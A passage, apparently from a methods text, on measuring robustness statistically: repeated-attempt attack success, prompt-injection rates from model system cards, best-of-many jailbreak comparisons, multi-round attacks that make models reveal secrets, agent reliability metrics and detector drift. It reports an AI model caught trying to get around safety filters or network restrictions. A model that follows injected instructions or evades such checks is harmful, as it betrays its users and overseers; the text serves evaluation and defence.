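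A reader who looks at the bounds for several confidence levels and picks a convenient one loses the guarantee, because the level then depends on the data. To allow this choice, Koobs and Koning use e-values. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent, so a value of 20 is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level. Koobs and Koning compute an e-value for every possible margin and plot the results as a curve. For each confidence level, the bound is the smallest margin with a large enough e-value. The guarantee then holds on average even if the reader chooses the level after seeing the curve, but the 95 percent bound is usually somewhat looser than the ordinary one.

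For most papers on robustness, Koobs and Koning's proposal is the more practical one. Researchers seldom know who will use the model or how much harm its errors will do, so any margin they set would be a guess, while a bound lets each user apply their own margin. But an author who reports a bound of 3.04 points still needs a margin, and a reason for it, to call the model robust. Users who see the bound before deciding what drop is tolerable may also be tempted, as the researchers were, to choose a margin that fits the result.

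The bound also applies only to the attack the researchers ran. A stronger attack could cause a drop far above 3.04 points, whatever the margin or confidence level.

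## Small failure rates over repeated attempts and long tasks

Researchers usually measure an accuracy drop using one attack on each input, but an attacker who fails once can often try again. An agent, which uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, may have to get dozens of steps right in a row. Even a precisely measured failure rate of 1 or 2 percent, well within the researchers' margin, can therefore become a high one over many attempts or steps.

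### An attacker who can try again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and no attempt affects any other. Each attempt fails with probability $1 - p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1 - p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
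| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. A defence that cuts the rate from 1 to 0.1 percent means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes a day's work, but a minor one if a script makes the attempts. An operator who locks an account after five failures limits the attacker to a 4.9 percent chance, even at the 1 percent rate.

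The formula can also greatly overstate the risk. A detector might always miss the same 1 percent of hostile connections and always catch the rest. Sending one connection 100 times then gives the same result every time, so the attacker's chance of success stays at 1 percent. But if the attacker can send a different connection each time, every attempt is a new draw, and the 63 percent applies again.

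Most systems fall between these extremes. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success per attempt on case $i$, where a case is one particular thing the attacker wants to achieve. If attempts on a case are independent, the share of $N$ cases that the attacker breaks within $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_i)^k \right].$$

Putting the average of the $p_i$ into the simple formula gives an upper bound on the result, because extra attempts add little on a case that is already easy to break. But the average alone doesn't determine the result, so testers have to attack each case repeatedly and report the share broken within, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

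### Attempts in the developers' own reports

Developers publish some figures of this kind in system cards, the test reports that accompany new language models. Anthropic reports success rates for indirect prompt injection against its Claude models by number of attempts. The Opus 5 figures below come from a passage of its card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for a model operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The last column applies the simple formula to the single-attempt rate.

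| Model | Success in 1 attempt (%) | Attempts allowed | Success within that many (%) | Simple formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63 | 99.2 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | over 99.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Every measured rate is below the formula's prediction, which is what we would expect if some cases are much harder to break than others. More than a third of the cases against Opus 4.5 were still unbroken after 100 attempts. Even so, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was ten times as high with 15 attempts as with one. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 grows from 0.3 points with one attempt to 3.5 points with 15.

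Attack success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

Other developers report less. According to a later VentureBeat article, OpenAI gave one robustness score, 0.963 for GPT-5.5 compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, while the cards from Google and Meta had no figure for prompt injection. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose by only 3.5 points, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent, but by the simple formula the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts rose from 3 to 43 percent. Real cases probably differ in difficulty, which would lower both of those chances. OpenAI's score can't be compared with Anthropic's rates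 because it covers known attacks, while Anthropic's rates come from an attacker that adapted to the model.

### The rule for counting attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare different quantities. A larger sample would not fix this mistake, which they liken to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

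Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a paper that reported success rates of 0.89 for a new jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established one, both against the model Llama 2. For each harmful request, the new method collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising. The established method got one response. If a single response has even a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98 percent. The new method could therefore have scored higher only because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues say a fairer test would also count the best of 392 tries for the established method, but they don't claim that the new method was worse.

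They then collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-response success rate stayed near 0.2, except at the settings that made the model's output most random, but the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests that had been easy, but raised it slightly above zero on many that had been nearly impossible, and a small chance can be enough to produce a success within 49 tries. For an extreme example, suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 20 percent. The best-of-49 rate is also 20 percent if 20 of them always succeed and 80 never do, but almost 100 percent if each request succeeds one time in five.

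Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as using an elaborate attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, the programs that decide whether a response is harmful, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide. Llama 2 is an old model, but more tries would give more chances of a success with any model that varies its answers.

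Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, independently each time, it will report at least one success in 50 attempts on 39 percent of requests, even against a model that never complied. A judge's errors can also differ between models. In one worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge overcounts successes against one system and undercounts them against the other.

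A success rate calculated over all attacks doesn't show how many environments the attacker broke. In a test of its browser agent, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment and computed the success rate as a share of all the attacks encountered. If such a test had 100 environments, a 1 percent rate would mean 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. An operator would want to know whether those successes were spread across all the environments or concentrated in one, since the rate could be the same in both cases.

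### Attempts that build on earlier ones

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but an attacker can learn from failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each, one language model has a task and a rule to follow, such as keeping a password secret, and another tries to make it break the rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both sides, and each pairing played every scenario five times, for 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started each round afresh.

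| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 broken (%) | GPT-5.4 broken (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro broken (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

If testing had stopped after the first round, the loss could have been reported as at most one point for every model. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the rates from that round aren't upper limits. The abstract Jain and colleagues published at ICML gives slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent, which they have since revised.

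Unlike the system-card figures, the 15-round total is higher than the simple formula predicts. If the first-round rate of 0.3 percent held for 15 independent rounds, the total would be 4.7 percent, less than half the actual figure. About two fifths of the excess came in rounds 2 and 3, when the attackers won 32 of the remaining 942 contests. That is about 1.7 percent per round, or five times the first-round rate.

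A separate test on three scenarios isolated the effect of learning from earlier attempts. Attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their previous attempts and the defender's replies, and none of 36 when they could not. The gap is too large to be chance, but 11 of the 13 wins came from one attacking model, so its size for other attackers is uncertain.

The defender's memory also affects the success rate. With the attacker's instructions held fixed, the rate was 57 percent against defenders that started each round afresh and 31 percent against those that remembered the conversation. A success rate "within 15 attempts" therefore also depends on what each side remembers between attempts.

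Averages over scenarios hide large differences between cases here too. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Opus revealed a secret 30 times and Gemini did so three times. When the attacker forged an instruction from someone in authority, the attack never worked on Opus but worked 26 times on Gemini. In the main test, no attack succeeded in six of the 21 scenarios. Jain and colleagues warn against using such small samples to rank models. The defending models could only write answers and had no tools to act on them. All three models now have successors, so the rates are less useful than the finding that a first-round score can miss nearly all of the failures.

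### Tasks with many steps

An attacker needs only one of many attempts to succeed, but an agent on a long task may need every step to succeed. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $s$, the whole task succeeds with probability $s^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
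| 97% | 73.7% | 21.8% | 0.2% |

Even a small drop in accuracy per step, from 98 to 97 percent, lowers the success rate on 50-step tasks by more than fourteen points. An agent would need 99.8 percent accuracy per step to finish 90 percent of these tasks, so losing even one point per step under attack would make it miss that target.

This calculation underestimates task success if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it corrects half of its errors, a 97 percent success rate per step becomes 98.5 percent, and the agent completes 47 percent of 50-step tasks instead of 22 percent. If it corrects nine errors in ten, it completes 86 percent. The calculation also underestimates task success if errors are concentrated in a few tasks. An agent that fails every step of 2 percent of its tasks and never fails elsewhere has an average success rate of 98 percent per step and completes 98 percent of its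 tasks.

Other circumstances make the calculation too optimistic. Testers often test a single step by giving the model a correct history and asking for the next action. In use, the history may contain a small mistake that makes later mistakes more likely. It is safest to measure whole tasks of the intended length, with and without the attack, and to treat any estimate from single steps as provisional.

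### The same accuracy from different answers

A model can also give different results on the same task from run to run. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each, using the model that each sequence had originally succeeded against. Only 125 of the 186 replays succeeded, even though the inputs were identical.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of variation. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks on average. The first always completes the same 80, while the second has an 80 percent chance of completing each task in each run. After five runs, the first agent will have completed 80 tasks all five times, but the second will have done so for only about 33. An operator can give the first agent's 20 hard tasks to a person, but can't predict which tasks the second agent will fail.

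Between two clean runs, with no attack, the second agent's result changes on 32 percent of tasks. If a tester runs it once clean and once under attack and 34 percent of results flip, nearly all of the flips may be ordinary variation. The agent's accuracy also varies between runs with a standard deviation of four points, so a two-point drop between single runs is very weak evidence that the attack had an effect. Testers should therefore repeat the clean run and compare the flips under attack with the flips between clean runs.

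Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US standards institute's draft guidance for language model tests, recommends that evaluators run each task several times and report the variation per task. It also advises against presenting a single run as proof that an agent can do something reliably.

### A reliability profile with twelve metrics

The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the same group. The paper borrows four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

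| Aspect | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take the actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and the like stay similar between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
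| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated 80 percent certain succeed 80 percent of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
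| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations were when it did |

For each robustness metric, they divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under change}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

Unless accuracy improves, this measure equals one minus the relative drop, so a fall from 80 to 78 percent gives 0.975. Like any comparison of averages, it misses changes that cancel out, such as one answer going from right to wrong while another goes from wrong to right.

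Outcome consistency depends on the share $\hat p_t$ of runs in which the agent completes task $t$. Averaged over $T$ tasks, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2 \hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. With five runs, four successes and one failure score 0.36. Outside readers noticed that an earlier version of the formula wrongly gave every task with mixed results a zero, an error that Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The corrected version describes the observed runs, so its scores are slightly too high as estimates for future runs. For example, an agent that randomly succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.20 over five runs instead of 0.

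Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks, dropping 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They ran each task five times, reworded its instructions in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Where possible, they turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output, so deployments that use it might be less consistent. They also audited the GAIA set-up and closed several routes by which agents could have looked up the answers.

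Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, improved only a little. Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions lowered their performance more, with scores on the tracker ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The most accurate agent on the tracker completed 80.0 percent of tasks and scored 0.90 on rewording, which corresponds to a loss of roughly eight percentage points of accuracy without any attacker.

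With five runs per task, an outcome consistency score of $C$ means that the results of two randomly chosen runs differ on $\tfrac{5}{8}(1 - C)$ of tasks. The most consistent agent on the tracker scored 0.87, so about 8 percent of its results changed between identical runs. Two agents with almost the same accuracy, 50.3 and 49.9 percent, scored 0.55 and 0.67, which means 28 and 21 percent of their results changed. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 percent, scored 0.80 because it failed most tasks every time, so a high consistency score is a good sign only when accuracy is also high.

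Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Serious rule violations were rare, and the most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could still have a good average.

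They discuss the objection that these measurements will become unnecessary as models improve, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. They answer that current agents are far from that point. They also accept that consistency is undesirable for some uses, such as brainstorming. A more important limit for claims of robustness is that they studied ordinary variation and excluded attacks. Their profile can show how much an agent's results vary when nobody is trying to change them, but measuring how much an attack changes them requires an attack test. Repeated runs in one test period also don't show whether the agent will change over the following months.

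### When a test finds no failures

A test may produce no failures at all, and then the observed rate of zero says little about how large the true rate could be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5 percent:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

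If a system has no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the statistical rule of three says with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of the rest. This bound depends on the number of scenarios, so more attempts in each one would not lower it. Similarly, a thousand rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand.

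Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large test. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that its monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. A million responses at that rate could include up to 100 such attempts. A developer would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures to show by testing alone that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the result would apply only to inputs like those tested.

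## Measuring stability over extended operation

An attack test measures accuracy at one point in time. If $a(t)$ is a model's accuracy under attack after $t$ days of use, a test at release estimates $a(0)$. More inputs make that estimate more precise but give no information about $a(90)$, because a detector that will work for years and one that will fail next month can give identical answers today. Inputs from several years don't help if researchers shuffle them before dividing them into training and test data. The model then trains on inputs from the same weeks as the test inputs, so the test doesn't measure its accuracy on inputs newer than its training data.

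### Four meanings of "stable"

Calling a model stable can mean that its software keeps running properly, that its data don't drift, that nobody has changed the model, or that attackers aren't learning to defeat it. Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In malware detection, the inputs drift when new apps use phone functions that didn't exist before. The relation drifts when harmless apps start to request a permission that used to be typical of malware.

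A detector can run for a year without crashing and still miss more attacks every month, so evidence that it is stable in one sense doesn't show that it is stable in the others. To measure one kind of change, a tester has to keep the others constant.

| Possible change | Keep fixed | Measure repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Software degrades | Model and traffic pattern | Memory, processing time, crashes, accuracy |
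| Data drift | Model and software | Accuracy on newly collected inputs |
| Someone changes the model | Test inputs | Answers to the same inputs |
| Attackers learn | Model and attack budget | Accuracy under new attacks by people who know the earlier results |

In ordinary use, all four can change together. A field test measures their combined effect, which is what matters to an operator, but finding the cause of a decline requires separate measurements.

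### A 24-hour run on physical routers

*Mitigating request flooding attack in named data networking using federated learning* (Benmaidi, Lagraa and colleagues, 2026) includes a stability test, which many papers on attack detection lack. Its system, FL-IFAshield, protects networks in which computers request content by name. Each router keeps a table of unanswered requests, which an attacker can fill by requesting content that doesn't exist. To detect these floods, FL-IFAshield uses a self-adjusting traffic threshold and a small neural network that the routers train together.

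Benmaidi and colleagues tested the system's resilience to "model drift and software aging" by running it for 24 hours on a testbed of 100 physical devices, alternating harmless surges in demand with attacks. Memory use stayed flat and never exceeded 36.2 MB, and the F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.012.

The run is good evidence that the software doesn't degrade within a day. It also supports a claim about memory over a longer period, because a leak of 0.5 MB a day might escape notice in a 24-hour run but would take more than five years to fill the 1 GB on each device. Other software faults take longer than a day to appear. For instance, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days.

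The run can't support claims of stability in the other three senses. The harmless traffic came from a generator with fixed settings, so it didn't drift the way real demand does. The run also covered only a single day, which makes a gradual decline hard to distinguish from a time-of-day effect. The routers combined their training updates every 60 seconds, or up to 1,440 times during the run, so the test measured a system that keeps retraining rather than one fixed model. Experimenters on a testbed know which requests are hostile, but routers in real use would need to get this information from somewhere to retrain.

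The attackers didn't learn during the run either. Benmaidi and colleagues argue that the neural network would catch an attacker who slows the flood to stay below the threshold, and that one who imitates normal requests would exceed the threshold. They concede that an attacker might manage both at once, but they consider this impractical and didn't test this combination.

The standard deviation of 0.012 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it ignores the order of the readings. If the F1 score had fallen steadily by 0.04 over the day, the standard deviation would have been about the same. One very bad reading could also be hidden among many good ones. With $n$ readings and a standard deviation of $s$, a single reading can lie as far from the mean as

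$$s \times \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

That allows one reading to be 0.056 below the mean if there were 24 hourly readings, or 0.46 below if there were 1,440 one-minute readings. Benmaidi and colleagues report neither the number of readings nor the lowest value.

In a separate test, they degraded the network connections with 5 percent packet loss and random delays of 50 milliseconds. The F1 score fell from 0.931 to 0.904, which they call "negligible" without having set a margin. This drop of 0.027 is more than twice the standard deviation over the day. It is also about as large as the drop to 0.906 when 20 of the 100 routers sent malicious training updates. An operator might accept such a drop, but would first need to know how many floods the system missed and how many legitimate users it blocked.

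The starting value is uncertain too. One table gives an average precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 0.961, an average recall (the share of attacks detected) of 0.977 and an F1 score of 0.931. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and these values would give about 0.969. Another table gives precision and recall of 0.942 and 0.921, which do give an F1 of 0.931.

### Many readings, little information

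Readings taken close together tend to resemble each other, because the same attack or surge affects several in a row. Suppose that neighbouring hourly readings have a correlation of $\rho$, and that the correlation falls to $\rho^k$ for readings $k$ hours apart. Among $n$ readings, $n-k$ pairs are $k$ hours apart. Adding up the contributions of all the pairs gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right],$$

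where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one reading. Independent readings would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the number of independent readings that would be equally precise. For long runs, it is close to

$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx n \times \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}.$$

With 24 readings and a correlation of 0.8, the bracket is 7.3 and the effective number of readings is 3.3, compared with 2.7 from the shortcut. A day of hourly readings is therefore worth about three independent ones. If the hourly standard deviation were 0.012, the standard error of the day's average would be 0.0066, compared with 0.0024 for independent readings. The spread of correlated readings also understates the true variation, here by about 15 percent on average.

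Reading the score more often doesn't help. If the correlation fades at the same rate per hour, 1,440 one-minute readings still give only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. A tester would have to run the system for about nine days to get the equivalent of 24 independent readings.

The value of 0.8 is illustrative because Benmaidi and colleagues don't report a correlation. But some correlation is likely in their run, because the threshold depends on recent traffic and each training update starts from the previous model. A tester can estimate $\rho$ from the readings.

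### Averages and the worst window

Suppose that a detector is 97 percent accurate all week except for six hours, when an attack lowers it to 60 percent. If traffic is even, its accuracy for the week is

$$\frac{162 \times 97 + 6 \times 60}{168} = 95.7 \text{ percent}.$$

A third of the week's errors fell within six hours, when the detector got two of every five inputs wrong. Its average accuracy for the week still dropped by only 1.3 points, to 95.7 percent, a drop small enough for many papers to call the detector stable. A detector that was 95.7 percent accurate every hour would have the same average but would never have such a high error rate.

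Reporting accuracy per window, a fixed stretch of operating time, reveals the difference. The result depends on the window's length. In this example, accuracy is 60 percent in the worst hour, 87.8 percent in the worst day and 95.7 percent in the worst week. Operators should set the window before the test, as they would a margin, and make it no longer than the shortest failure that would hurt them.

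Very short windows have the opposite problem, because they can show large drops by chance. If a detector's true accuracy is a constant 97 percent and each hour has 100 labelled inputs, the worst of 168 hours will typically show about 92 percent. With 1,000 inputs an hour, the worst will be about 95.5 percent. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low worst window reflects a failure unless the report gives the number of inputs in it. A low window is more convincing evidence of a failure if it is one of two or three in a row or coincides with a known attack.

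### Testing in order of date

Researchers can measure the effect of time without waiting if their data have dates. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes how to do this for malware detectors. The study re-tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 under the usual test, cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, the same detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32.

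Random splits give higher scores because malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, so the detector is tested on malware related to what it was trained on. In use, it also has to recognise families that didn't exist when it was trained.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training input must be older than every test input.
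2. Within each test window, the malicious and harmless inputs must come from the same period. Otherwise, the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by their use of recently introduced phone functions.
3. The share of malicious inputs in the test must match the share in real use.

The third rule has a large effect on the measured score. One of the detectors, trained on data with 90 percent malware and tested on later apps, had an F1 score of 0.96 when 90 percent of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10 percent were. A test with fewer harmless apps produces fewer false alarms, which raises the score even though the detector is no better at recognising malware.

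They summarise performance over time as the area under its curve. If $f_k$ is the score in window $k$ and there are $N$ windows,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_N}{N-1}.$$

A perfect detector has an area of 1. They recommend computing each month's score from that month's apps alone, because a running total smooths out sudden falls. Over 24 months, the two detectors had areas of 0.58 and 0.32, and a neural network had 0.64. The detector with an area of 0.58 did better than the neural network for the first few months, so the better choice depends on how soon the owner will retrain.

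The area is still an average, so a detector that declines steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 gets the same 0.6 as one that stays at 0.6 throughout. The area works well for ranking detectors, but a claim of stability also needs the monthly curve and its lowest point.

A random split can still estimate how well a detector would work without drift, if it follows the rules on matching periods and realistic shares. An attack test on randomly split data also leaves out drift, because it measures both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on inputs from the training period.

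### How large drift can be

Time-ordered tests have since covered longer periods. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps from five years and concluded that detectors need regular retraining and retuning to stay stable. They found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files, so the Android results don't apply to all malware.

The drift is larger over a decade. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, but kept the last month of each year for a test with little drift. The table gives the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

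| Test period | F1 score (%) | Malware missed (%) | False alarms among harmless apps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 1.3 |

The share of malware missed is the best evidence of drift here, because F1 also depends on how common malware is in the test. Haque and colleagues had relatively little malware for 2017 and for the years from 2023 onward. Over time, their detector raised fewer false alarms but missed much more malware. In a set of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, it would have raised about 122 alarms at first and 48 in the later years. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might conclude that attacks had become less common.

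The standard deviations of the later F1 scores were 27 to 28 points, mostly because scores varied so much from year to year, so an eight-year average predicts little about any single year. The size of the decline also depends on the data. On another collection of Android apps, the same type of detector's score fell from 86.0 in the year after training to 68.2 in 2015 to 2018.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other information about an app would stay useful for longer. It compared features of the app's code, its behaviour in a sealed test environment, and the structure of its function calls. With code features alone, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 91.6 percent to 40.3 percent on somewhat later apps and 35.7 percent on much later ones. The best combination of features scored 92.6, 39.7 and 47.9 percent, so it did better than code features alone on the much later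 apps but no better on the somewhat later ones. The two studies share several researchers and the same source of apps, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Changing the detector's threshold might recover part of the lost F1 score without retraining. In the code-feature test, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks malware above harmless apps across all thresholds, fell from 98.4 to 84.0 percent. The detector therefore still ranked malware fairly well. Choosing a new threshold would require recent apps with correct labels.

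Haque and colleagues consider adaptation by malware authors the most significant cause of drift. They mention SoumniBot, a trojan that disguises the file in which an app declares its contents. Their experiment can't separate such adaptation from ordinary changes in apps and in Android, and the malware authors were trying to evade commercial antivirus products, not these detectors. The experiment shows the results of many years of general adaptation by attackers, unlike the adaptive tests of language models described earlier, in which attackers studied one particular defence.

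Models can also deteriorate without hostile input. In 2022, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* tested four types of forecasting model on 32 data sets and found that quality declined over time in 91 percent of the 128 combinations. Error sometimes grew gradually, sometimes stayed low for a long time before growing explosively, and sometimes became more and more unpredictable. Changes in the data couldn't fully explain this, because some models performed well on data on which others failed. Given the explosive cases, a few months of low error don't show that a model will remain stable.

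### Models that change under the same name

When a company uses a language model through a provider's online service, the provider can change the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. Both models are now obsolete, but the result of an attack test on any current service likewise applies only to the version tested.

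Asking the same questions repeatedly, as Chen and colleagues did, isolates changes in the model because the inputs stay the same. *ChatLog* (2023) did this every day and every month with questions from 21 benchmarks. Frequent repeats show roughly when a change happened, which two snapshots three months apart can't do.

Providers typically offer fixed versions to prevent such surprises. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they may still change the software or hardware behind a fixed version, or modify the model to block new jailbreaks. The paper proposes a check that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. It can detect a change as small as one step of additional training, but only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026)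 frames change detection as a statistical test for users who see only the model's answers. The null hypothesis is that the model hasn't changed, and the aim is to reject it with as few queries as possible.

Neither method measures whether the change matters. An update that blocks a jailbreak could make the model more robust, and a switch to fewer bits per number could change some answers without changing accuracy, so a detected change is a reason to repeat the attack test. Without such checks, operators may not notice a change for some time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the time to detect an unannounced update at between 24 hours and several weeks, and warns that monitoring error rates won't reveal it.

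### Late labels and other obstacles

Accuracy over time is hard to measure because someone has to establish the correct answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), written for NIST, collects such obstacles from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One of the papers it cites describes labels for live data as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

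Antivirus verdicts on whether an app is malicious take about a year to settle, which is partly why Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016. An operator who waited for settled labels would learn of a fall in accuracy about a year late. For the same reason, some labels on the newest apps in Haque and colleagues' collection may still change.

Labelling a random sample promptly is often feasible. At 97 percent accuracy, about 1,100 labelled inputs per window give a margin of error of one percentage point. Khalil and colleagues' field test had roughly 1,140 independently confirmed samples a day, which would be enough to estimate daily accuracy across the five organisations if the samples were representative and independent. A sudden collapse takes far fewer labels to detect. At 20 labels an hour, six hours at 60 percent accuracy would reveal about 48 errors instead of the usual 3 or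 4.

Operators without labels can monitor the inputs and the model's outputs for unusual changes. This gives an earlier warning but doesn't measure accuracy. Opening a new office can change a company's inputs without affecting accuracy, while an intruder who imitates normal traffic can lower accuracy with no noticeable change in the inputs.

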